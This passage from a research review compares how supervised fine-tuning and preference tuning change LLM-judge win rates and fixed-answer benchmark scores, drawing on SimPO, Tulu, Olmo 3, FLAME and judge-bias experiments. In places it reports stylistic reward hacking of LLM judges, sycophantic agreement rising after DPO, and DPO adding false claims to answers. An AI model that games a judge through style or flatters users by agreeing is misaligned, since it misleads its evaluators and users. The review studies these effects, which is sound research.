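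The two tables also give different values for some of the same scores. Before preference tuning, the UltraChat model scores 9.2 on Arena-Hard in the first table and 4.36 in the second, although its other scores are identical. Replacing 4.36 with 9.2 in the second table changes the three correlations to −0.78, −0.82 and 0.22. After DPO, the model's safety score is 48.5 in the first table and 46.8 in the second.

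The lower Arena-Hard figure, 4.36, is more likely to be right. Meng and colleagues followed the same recipe, training Llama-3-8B on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback, and their model scored 3.3 after SFT and 15.9 after DPO. With a starting score of 4.36, the UltraChat model's odds would also rise by a factor of 3.5, in line with Tulu and Magpie. DPO's gain on Arena-Hard would then be 9.4 points instead of 4.6, which would widen the gap between judge-scored and fixed-answer results.

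The correct safety score is harder to determine. In the second table, 48.5 is IPO's score, so someone may have copied the wrong row into the first table. If 46.8 is correct, DPO lowered UltraChat's safety score by 1.1 points instead of raising it by 0.6. The three experiments would then include one large safety gain, one small loss and one change too small to distinguish from zero, which would not support a general claim that DPO makes models safer.

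It is well established that preference tuning raises judge scores. Meng and colleagues tested nine preference-tuning methods, including their own, on two open base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All nine raised both models' Arena-Hard scores.

The drop in knowledge scores has no settled explanation, but DPO training may make good answers rarer along with bad ones, because the DPO loss can fall even while the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely. With β at 0.1, halving the probability of the preferred answer and quartering that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.66. ORPO, the only method that did not lower the knowledge score, has an SFT term that pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. That fits the explanation, but it is a single case, and Feuer and colleagues did not test it.

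### More data and more varied prompts in SFT

Fixed-answer scores responded more clearly to SFT, the first stage of post-training, than to preference tuning. Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3-8B trained on SFT datasets of very different sizes. Dataset size and prompt variety predicted fixed-answer scores better than how the datasets' makers selected the examples. World knowledge, instruction following and safety all rose with the amount of data, instruction following most of all, but Arena-Hard scores did not follow this trend. When they added models based on Mistral-7B, the correlations weakened on all four measures but the trends stayed the same.

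At this stage, models trained on different datasets can rank very differently on judge scores and fixed-answer scores. Of the three SFT models in the DPO experiment, Tulu had the best score in every fixed-answer category and the worst on Arena-Hard, while Magpie led on Arena-Hard and came last in instruction following and safety. Bagel, a mixture of about four million examples, was among the best models on fixed-answer tests of coding and language, but it scored only 8.4 on a version of Arena-Hard with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and modified instructions, compared with 40.8 for Magpie.

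Magpie was the largest of the three datasets in the DPO experiment, so it is also a counterexample to the idea that size alone matters. A trend across many datasets can have such exceptions, but its cause is uncertain. The datasets differ in source and quality as well as size, and some of the models came from other laboratories with unknown settings. Feuer and colleagues stopped training their own Llama models after two passes through the data or 10,000 steps, whichever came first, so a larger dataset also meant more training, up to the step limit.

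The evidence on data variety comes from a comparison of two general-purpose assistants, Bagel and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, with six models trained on narrower datasets. On coding, Bagel scored 18.6 and Llama 3 Instruct scored 18.3. The best narrow model, MetaMath, scored 12.6, even though it was trained on mathematics problems. Replete Coder, trained on a coding dataset seven times as large, scored 5.3. This suggests that training on a large amount of one kind of data does not guarantee even the skill that data is meant to teach.

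The general-purpose models' lead is less certain. Their coding scores have intervals of ±6.9, so the margin over MetaMath could be due to chance. In mathematics, a model trained on the narrow Numina dataset scored 13.0, close to Llama 3 Instruct's 13.8, with less than a third as many examples. Both general-purpose models had more training data than any of the others. Bagel's training included preference optimization as well as SFT, and Meng and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Llama 3 Instruct had preference training too. Variety is only one of several possible reasons for the general-purpose models' better scores.

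A larger study partly supports this. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 SFT models from many base models under controlled conditions. Some combinations of training data and task worked well for every base model, while the results of others varied widely between models. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was the most consistent predictor of success, and often a better one than the apparent similarity between the training data and the benchmark. A rule about data size based mainly on one base model may therefore not apply to others.

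### Pretraining's share

Feuer and colleagues present their SFT result as contradicting *LIMA*, a 2023 paper in which Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, neither stage of post-training should add much knowledge.

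Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. They propose to measure how much information someone has to add to a model to make it good at a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, this is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

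$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

In practice the program is a Python script plus whatever it needs to adapt the model, such as compressed training examples, a small set of extra weights or a prompt. No one can compute the length of the shortest possible program, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs for school mathematics, translation and instruction following, using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough to reach strong performance.

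They then compared a model's checkpoints from different stages of training. Strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but reaching the pretrained model's best performance usually required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same performance.

This partly reconciles the two sides. Zhou and colleagues can be right that a small dataset makes a capable assistant, and Feuer and colleagues can also be right that scores keep rising with more data. A higher fixed-answer score after SFT may mean that the model has learned something new, or only that it more reliably uses what it had already learned. SOS-Bench cannot distinguish between these because it records only whether the answer is right. The DPO experiment cannot measure how much pretraining contributes either, because all of its models started from the same pretrained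 base.

### SFT against preference tuning

In the DPO experiment, the choice of SFT dataset affected fixed-answer scores more than adding DPO did. The choice of dataset made a difference of 7.2 points in instruction following, 6.7 in safety and 2.3 in world knowledge, while adding DPO changed these scores by at most 2.0, 5.0 and 1.8 points. A developer would have gained more on these tests by picking Tulu for SFT than by adding DPO to either of the other models.

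The SFT datasets contained between 200,000 and 450,000 examples, whereas every DPO run used the same 60,000 or so prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that preference optimization is inherently weak. Feuer and colleagues expect that a larger preference dataset could change the result significantly. In one version of their abstract, they wrote that SFT, "and not the PO stage", has the greatest impact on alignment. In the abstract they presented at ICLR in April 2025, they claim only that SFT has "a large impact", which is closer to what the experiment supports.

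The content of the preference pairs probably matters as much as their number. Bhatia and colleagues tracked how models respond to contested questions, such as whether to stop immigration, at many points during post-training. They had GPT-4o classify each response as supportive, neutral or opposed. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral response on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. DPO on UltraFeedback then shifted no stance by more than 0.13 on any of the three topics in their table.

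Bhatia and colleagues trace the small effect to the data. The preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback mostly take similar positions and differ in wording, tone and length. To test this explanation, they generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were the preferred ones, DPO raised the probability of a supportive response on immigration by 0.53. DPO can therefore change a model's positions considerably if the paired answers take different positions.

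That is also a plausible explanation for the SOS-Bench results. If most pairs differ in style, DPO will mainly teach style, and a judge that responds to style will score the model much higher. But Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions, not accuracy, and their conclusion that preference optimization barely changes opinions holds better for DPO than for other methods. SimPO, Meng and colleagues' method, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 with the same UltraFeedback data. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, had raised support for immigration by only 0.15.

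There is some evidence that SFT also matters more for safety in much larger and newer models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied Gemini's SFT data to a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the researchers, who warn against extending it to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

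Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one judge-scored benchmark, because of cost, and one preference dataset, and that they tested only in English. They do not claim that other judges have the same biases, and they left the effect of model size to later work. Size could matter a great deal, especially for the loss of knowledge. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also found that preference training could lower scores on capability tests, but only in small models. An eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 is small by today's standards, so the loss may not occur in the assistants most people now use.

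## Do other studies find the same gap in knowledge, factuality and safety?

Other studies also find that preference tuning raises judge scores more reliably than fixed-answer scores, but most do not find a clear loss of knowledge. MMLU scores barely change in the 2024 experiments. Scores for mathematics, truthfulness and safety can rise or fall substantially, depending on the preference data and the starting model. In one family of open models from 2025, preference tuning improved almost every fixed-answer score.

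### Knowledge and reasoning in 2024 models

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning method used in the older recipe with a separate reward model. They started from Tulu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and repeated the main experiment with Llama 3 8B. They used UltraFeedback as the preference data, as did Feuer and colleagues.

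| Model | MMLU | Reasoning | Coding | TruthfulQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, SFT | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| with DPO | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 |
| with PPO | 55.4 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 72.3 | 91.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 58.0 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 92.8 |
| with DPO | 59.4 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| with PPO | 58.5 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 91.8 |

The reasoning score averages GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The safety score combines ToxiGen, whose prompts are meant to elicit toxic text about particular groups, with XSTest, which checks that a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look similar. The PPO rows use a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

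MMLU scores never fell by more than 0.1 points, so these runs do not reproduce the loss of world knowledge on SOS-Bench. The effect on reasoning is less clear, because the same preference data and method raised scores by 3.1 points in Llama 2 and lowered them by 2.4 in Llama 3.

Judge scores and fixed-answer scores could also rise together. PPO raised the Llama 2 model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 5.0 to 26.7 and its GSM8K score from 46.0 to 58.0. But the version with the higher win rate was not always better at mathematics. When Ivison and colleagues trained the reward model on a wider mixture of preference data, the win rate rose further, to 31.6, while GSM8K reached only 51.5 and the average over all 11 benchmarks was a point lower than with the first reward model.

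Judge-scored and ground-truth results also diverged within a single training run. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for three passes through the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, but IFEval peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K peaked at the end of it. MMLU stayed roughly level.

The SimPO experiments cover more methods, nine in all, which Meng and colleagues applied to two models they had trained with SFT themselves and two finished assistants from Meta and Mistral. Each assistant wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small reward model chose the best and worst as the training pair. All 36 combinations of method and model raised the Arena-Hard score. The fixed-answer results for the same models, reported in the paper's appendix, give the following average changes across the nine methods.

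| Starting model | Arena-Hard | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Correlation, Arena-Hard and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, own SFT | +7.0 | −0.4 | +8.4 | −1.3 | −0.19 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | +6.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −2.3 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B, own SFT | +9.6 | −0.5 | +9.9 | −6.2 | −0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | +7.0 | −0.5 | +4.8 | −10.4 | −0.83 |

MMLU scores fell by 0.3 points on average. TruthfulQA scores rose in 33 of the 36 cases, while scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, fell in 29. In one of the largest drops, R-DPO lowered Llama 3 Instruct's GSM8K score from 68.7 to 43.9 while raising its Arena-Hard score from 22.3 to 33.1.

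The last column of the table compares the nine methods with one another. In every row, methods that scored higher on Arena-Hard tended to score lower on GSM8K. Only the two Llama correlations are clearly different from zero (the 95% intervals are −0.95 to −0.24 and −0.96 to −0.37), and nine variations on one training recipe are not independent samples. Still, Feuer and colleagues' five methods showed the same negative relation with world knowledge, and the evidence here is stronger because the relation appears with several starting models. It does not hold for every benchmark with fixed answers, since Arena-Hard correlated positively with TruthfulQA (0.77) for Llama 3 Instruct.

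Mathematics may therefore account for part of the loss of world knowledge on SOS-Bench, which counts mathematics in that category. Meng and colleagues suggest that the drop in mathematics scores could come from preference training, which can make good answers less likely along with bad ones. This matters particularly in mathematics, where a single changed digit makes a right answer wrong. They also suggest the choice of training data and a possible mismatch between the chat format in training and the format of the test. Such a mismatch could lower the scores without an equal loss of mathematical ability. Nobody has separated these causes for the SimPO models. ORPO, whose SFT term should protect good answers, raised GSM8K scores in both models that the researchers trained but lowered them by about four points in both finished assistants.

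### Olmo 3 and checkable rewards

The clearest counterexample to a general gap is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It is trained in the same three stages as Tulu 3, an open recipe from 2024: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer and the result is the reward. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores after each stage for the Instruct models, which answer directly, and the Think models, which write long reasoning first. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter versions.

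| Test | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RL | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think RL | Think, longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| GPQA | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
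| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

PopQA asks short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests whether models follow checkable instructions of types not in the training data. The AlpacaEval figures include AlpacaEval's own length adjustment.

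DPO raised the Instruct model's win rate by 27.5 points and improved 17 of the 19 other measures in the full results. It also improved 17 of the 19 in the seven-billion-parameter version. Most of the differences are too large to be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.2 on AlpacaEval.

The way the developers made the preference pairs probably explains much of this. For most pairs, no judge compared the answers. The developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, assuming the large model would usually be better. They call the method delta learning because the model learns from the difference between the two answers. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo Think model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage, compared with 83.2 for the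 large Qwen model and 35.1 for the small one. More SFT on the large model's answers lowered the Olmo model's average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

So the same good answers did harm when used as examples to imitate but helped when used as one side of a comparison. As in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, DPO seems to teach the model whatever separates the paired answers, so the model can learn something about correctness if the pairs differ in correctness.

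The developers also tried pairs of answers rated by a judge. They updated an older pipeline with a better judge, GPT-4.1, and newer models to write the answers, but performance was worse than with their previous preference dataset. They suspect that all the answers had become too good to differ in a useful way. They then made sure that the candidates always included weak models and that the judge's lowest-rated answer became the rejected one, which they describe as critical to the quality of the data. For chat prompts, they also removed pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, so that the model would not just learn to write more.

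There are two reasons to be cautious about the gains. First, the developers used the same suite of tests to choose their data mixture, learning rate and final candidates, so they selected for high fixed-answer scores, which researchers who tune for AlpacaEval do not do. Second, the Instruct model began as a Think model and scored only 8.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT on direct answers, compared with 66.2 for the Think model after its own SFT. Some of the gain from DPO may therefore have come from restoring the model's earlier ability to work through problems at length.

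Instruction following did not always benefit. In the Think models, DPO lowered IFEval by 3.3 points at 32 billion parameters and 2.0 at seven billion. The smaller drop is the more reliable one, because it comes from an average of three runs. (A separate summary gives slightly different IFEval scores for the larger model, with a drop of only 1.4.)

RLVR reversed that loss, raising the 32-billion-parameter Think model's IFEval score from 80.6 to 89.0. An answer to an instruction-following prompt earned a reward of 1 if it met every condition and 0 otherwise. The training prompts used the same kinds of conditions as IFEval, so some of the gain may come from practice with those conditions. IFBench is better evidence. The model's score there rose from 34.4 to 47.6, then to 68.1 when the developers extended training from 750 steps to 2,300.

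Over the same period, the judge-scored AlpacaEval result fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2, and then to 69.1, the same as after SFT. By then the model was far better than its SFT version at following checkable instructions, and it scored 12 points higher on AIME 2025 and 19 points higher on safety. Similarly, the Instruct model lost ten points on AlpacaEval while its AIME 2025 score more than doubled. Judge-scored benchmarks can therefore miss large improvements, as well as show gains that tests with fixed answers don't confirm. The answers may have become less pleasant to read, which would be a loss that fixed-answer tests can't detect.

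Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered PopQA scores in all four Olmo 3 models. DPO had raised each score by about four or five points, and two of the models ended below their SFT score. A reward for correct mathematics and code does little to preserve a model's recall of obscure facts.

The last stage also used a judge. About a fifth of the Think prompts were general chat, and another model, Qwen3 32B, scored the answers to these, sometimes with a reference answer. This seems to have helped. When the developers trained only on instruction-following prompts, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores, while training on the mix of prompts reached a similar IFEval score without lowering the AlpacaEval score.

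The developers also ran each stage separately on the seven-billion-parameter Think model. Across ten fixed-answer tests, DPO alone raised the average from 70.1 to 72.7, RLVR raised it to 71.9, and the two together raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run. DPO contributed at least as much as RLVR's checkable rewards, although only RLVR improved MMLU and IFEval.

### Factual accuracy in long answers

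Multiple-choice tests cannot show how many false claims a model makes when it writes freely. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured this with FActScore, an automatic method that splits an answer into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia. If answer $i$ contains $c_i$ supported claims and $f_i$ unsupported ones, the score over $N$ answers is

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{c_i+f_i}$$

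The score is an average over answers, so it can differ from the proportion of supported claims in the whole collection.

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then applied DPO. They made the preference pairs by having the SFT model judge how well its own answers followed the instruction. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model to the SFT model 72.9% of the time. They measured accuracy on 183 biographies, the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that call for facts, and 141 knowledge questions from the FAVA collection.

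| Test | FActScore, SFT | FActScore, DPO | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share of added claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7 | 42.3 | 21.1 to 24.6 | 26.8 to 35.0 | 30% |
| AlpacaEval facts | 38.6 | 41.6 | 16.7 to 22.9 | 29.0 to 34.6 | 53% |
| FAVA | 54.4 | 52.9 | 21.2 to 28.1 | 25.8 to 26.8 | 87% |

The proportion of claims that were correct did not change much, and it rose on one of the three tests. But the answers consistently got longer, by 64% on AlpacaEval prompts, and contained more correct and more false claims. On biographies, an average answer gained 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones. Readers who don't check every claim are more likely to come away with a false belief, though those who do may welcome the extra material. The judge preferred the longer answers overall, but the 72.9% figure covers all AlpacaEval prompts,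 and Lin and colleagues did not report a separate one for biographies.

SFT lowered the biography score more than DPO did. The base model scored 53.1 when its prompt contained five example biographies. SFT lowered that by 8.4 points, and DPO by another 2.4. Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B, which was trained with both methods on proprietary data, beat the DPO model in 66.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons. But it scored only 33.2 on the biographies, with 43.6 false claims per answer.

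A smaller experiment suggests why SFT hurts accuracy. Lin and colleagues had the Llama 2 7B base model write training biographies, and letting it look things up raised its accuracy score from 39.1 to 55.4. But training on the looked-up biographies produced a less accurate model than training on the unaided ones (35.7 against 37.9). Adding DPO, with the looked-up biographies as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers, lowered the score to 23.5. The likely reason is that the looked-up biographies contained facts the model had not learned, so training on them taught it to make claims it had no basis for, including about other people.

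This suggests that more truthful preference data does not always produce a more truthful model. The preferred answers in that experiment were more accurate, but DPO improved accuracy, to 41.6, only when both answers in a pair came from the model itself and the preferred answer was the one with the higher FActScore.

Lin and colleagues applied the lesson to the 70B model by using the model's own answers in SFT for prompts that call for facts, and by adding preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy. The new model scored 47.9 on biographies, up from 42.3 for the model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO, and its false claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per answer. The judge preferred the new model 51.2% of the time. Judge scores can therefore rise without an increase in false claims, but in this case that required a separate signal for accuracy.

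Newer models show a similar pattern. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that standard DPO often made them less factual. The hallucination rate rose from 0.182 to 0.238 in Qwen2-7B, from 0.072 to 0.092 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.098 to 0.142 in Gemma-2-2B. A version of DPO that gives extra weight to factual differences lowered the rate in all seven models. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, from 0.424 to 0.084, though that model became slightly less helpful. The paper attributes the increases to standard DPO rewarding fluent and confident answers whether or not they are correct. That is plausible, but the rate could also have risen because the models wrote longer answers.

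### Truthfulness, bias and privacy

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) report the most negative results. They trained three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first applied SFT to each model using the preferred answers, then applied PPO and DPO separately. The percentages below are relative changes from the original model, averaged over the four models and both methods.

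| Property | What the test measured | Change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognizing that 983 described actions are wrong | 31% better | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA | 25% worse | SFT |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | 150% more | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing details that the user had asked it to keep private | 12% more | PPO or DPO |
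| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Negligible | None |

Most of the loss in truthfulness and most of the rise in bias, the two worst results, had already happened by the end of SFT, so preference optimization was not their main cause. SFT also slightly raised toxicity, because some of the preferred answers it trained the models to imitate were toxic. PPO and DPO then lowered toxicity, because the rejected answers were more toxic than the preferred ones (8.6% scored as highly toxic, compared with 5.7%).

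The improvement in ethics and the increase in bias may both come from the model becoming more willing to say "yes". In the bias test, the model has to say whether it agrees with a statement, and "yes" counts against it. In the ethics test, it has to say whether an action is against human morality. Every action on the list is wrong, so "yes" is always correct, and the test cannot distinguish better moral judgment from a habit of agreeing. Li and colleagues attribute the bias result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

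The study also tests only half of the claim about judge scores, because it includes no judge-scored benchmark and so cannot show that these models would have appeared to improve on one. The models are small and date from 2023. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research did not find them inherently more trustworthy in these respects. However, that research concerns the effect of model size, while they are predicting the effect of training.

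Li and colleagues' result for truthfulness conflicts with the two studies that found TruthfulQA scores rising. The conflict is sharpest with Ivison and colleagues, who also used Anthropic's preference data. DPO on that data raised Tulu 2's TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 65.6 and its safety score from 91.8 to 93.1. But Ivison and colleagues started from a finished SFT model and trained it only on the preference pairs, whereas Li and colleagues first trained much weaker models to imitate the preferred answers. Most of the truthfulness was lost in that imitation stage, so the difference in training may explain part of the conflict.

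The method used to score TruthfulQA could also matter. Li and colleagues had models choose from a list, while Ivison and colleagues had them write answers, which two trained classifiers then marked as truthful and informative. Lin and colleagues scored written answers by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers. After DPO, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on one standard measure of overlap, BLEU, but rose from 0.20 to 0.54 on another, ROUGE. They attribute these opposite results to the DPO model's longer answers. A gain on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence of truthfulness than the benchmark's name implies, particularly when the answers have also changed in length.

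Contamination is a less likely explanation for the gains that Ivison and colleagues found. UltraFeedback originally contained 811 prompts from TruthfulQA, but they removed these for the main experiments. When they trained on those prompts alone, the TruthfulQA score fell to 55.7, though such a small dataset might have had little effect anyway.

Sycophancy has persisted in newer models, including ones whose fixed-answer scores improved. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B after each stage and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. The delta-learning pairs, which the Olmo developers added to improve ability, produced more sycophantic agreement than the GPT-judged pairs. The preference tuning that improved 17 of 19 measures in the Instruct model therefore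 also appears to have made Olmo 3 models more likely to agree with users, and none of the tests in the main results was designed to detect that.

### What recurs and what depends on the preference data

Ivison and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how much the preference data matters. They trained Tulu 2 13B with DPO on each of 14 datasets separately, starting from the same model each time.

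| Measure | SFT only | Lowest of 14 | Highest of 14 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0 | 50.9 | 4.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 8.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 54.7 | 69.3 | 14.6 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 58.1 | 93.1 | 35.0 |

The choice of dataset had little effect on MMLU but a large effect on safety. Chatbot Arena votes produced the two lowest safety scores, 67.3 with the 2023 votes and 58.1 with the 2024 votes, while no other dataset lowered safety below 89.5. Apart from UltraFeedback, the same votes also gave the largest gains in the study's instruction-following score, which is partly judge-scored. Ivison and colleagues infer that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Voters might also have marked down refusals, which would lower the XSTest half of the safety score, but the combined figure does not show which half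 fell. The training method had some effect too, since PPO on the 2023 votes left safety at 79.4.

A larger dataset did not help. Training Tulu 2 on 500,000 preference pairs from Reddit and similar sites left its MMLU score unchanged and lowered its coding score by nearly five points, although Feuer and colleagues had expected that more preference data might change their results significantly. Training on HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, worked as well on average as training on Anthropic's data, with about 159,000. In HelpSteer and the better version of UltraFeedback, each answer gets separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, which are then averaged. Ivison and colleagues found that this worked better than asking for one overall judgment.

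In most of these studies, preference tuning raises judge scores by much more than it changes MMLU. It also tends to make models write more, and in free writing the extra text adds false claims. Feuer and colleagues also reported a small, consistent loss of world knowledge, but that result is less general. It fits the drop in mathematics scores among the SimPO models, but the 2024 studies show little loss on MMLU, and Olmo 3 Instruct gained two to three points.

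Whether preference training improves or worsens a model's mathematics, truthfulness and safety depends on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones and on what the model could already do. Training on Arena votes made Tulu 2 much less safe, while training on Anthropic's pairs made it slightly safer. Olmo 3's mathematics improved after training on pairs of answers from a strong model and a very weak one. A win rate measured after training does not show whether a model improved or got worse in these areas.

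## What do judges reward when they compare answers?

LLM judges heavily mark down a rude tone or a stripped-down explanation, but they often don't penalize a single false statement. It is less clear whether Feuer and colleagues were right to conclude that judges value style above correctness. In their data, judges' ratings for style, completeness and correctness rose and fell together, and the experiment meant to separate them changed the tone throughout each answer but only one fact. In 2026 tests that kept the content fixed, style did affect scores, by an amount that varied widely between judges.

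### Five criteria and an overall verdict

Feuer and colleagues rewrote the instructions for Arena-Hard-Auto so that the judge compares each pair of answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They told the judge not to favour longer answers or ones that resemble its own writing, and not to let one criterion influence another. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as judges. Each model under test received an overall score and a score on each criterion. The correlations below are across models, averaged over the four judges.

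| Criterion | What the instructions ask for | Pearson correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Varied words and sentences, no formulaic lists or summaries, a friendly tone | 0.999 |
| Completeness | Everything the reader needs in order to understand the answer | 0.963 |
| Correctness | True statements, and obedience to every instruction in the prompt | 0.881 |
| Safety | No help with the parts of a request that are illegal or harmful | 0.727 |
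| Conciseness | No rambling or unnecessary detail | 0.114 |

For every judge, the style score correlated almost perfectly with the overall score. A fine-tuned Llama with eight billion parameters also scored higher than GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to the Llama model's "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" answers and call it stylistic reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score through style without becoming better.

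But a criterion's correlation with winning doesn't measure how much weight the judge gives it. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, probably because few of the mostly technical prompts raise a safety question. Scores that differ so little can't do much to predict which model wins, even if the judge would immediately reject a dangerous answer.

The scores for style and correctness are also hard to tell apart. If two variables correlate with a third at $r_1$ and $r_2$, their correlation with each other must lie within

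$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

The correlations of 0.999 for style and 0.881 for correctness imply a correlation between the two of 0.86 to 0.90. This range is approximate because the inputs are averages over four judges. Models with good style scores mostly had good correctness scores too, which is unsurprising in a group that runs from OPT-125M to GPT-4.

The same overlap appears in single comparisons. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments to look for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among many measured ones. Three factors, which they named quality, accuracy and brevity, accounted for about 64% of the variance.

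| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Correctness, completeness and style load about equally on the main factor. The loadings across all factors imply a correlation of 0.81 between correctness and style, and 0.90 between completeness and style. When GPT-4o preferred an answer's style, it usually rated that answer more correct too.

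The correlations have two plausible explanations. Better models may write better and make fewer mistakes, or the judge may form one general impression and apply it to every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. The correlations don't show that the impression came from style in either case. The separate loading of 0.57 on accuracy suggests that GPT-4o sometimes rated correctness independently, though the other two criteria load on that factor too.

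### One wrong fact against a new tone throughout

Feuer and colleagues tested how a judge responds when only one quality of an answer changes. They took the answers of their top-scoring model, the Magpie model after DPO, and made four altered sets. GPT-4o-mini wrote three of the sets, with instructions to change the style but not the core meaning. The team made the fourth, a set of wrong answers, by hand. GPT-4o-mini also judged the results.

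| Version | Alteration | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | As few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong | One important fact changed in each answer | 13% |
| Concise | As short as possible, without tips, commentary or comments in code | 63% |
| Sarcastic | As rude and jeering as possible without being toxic | 96% |

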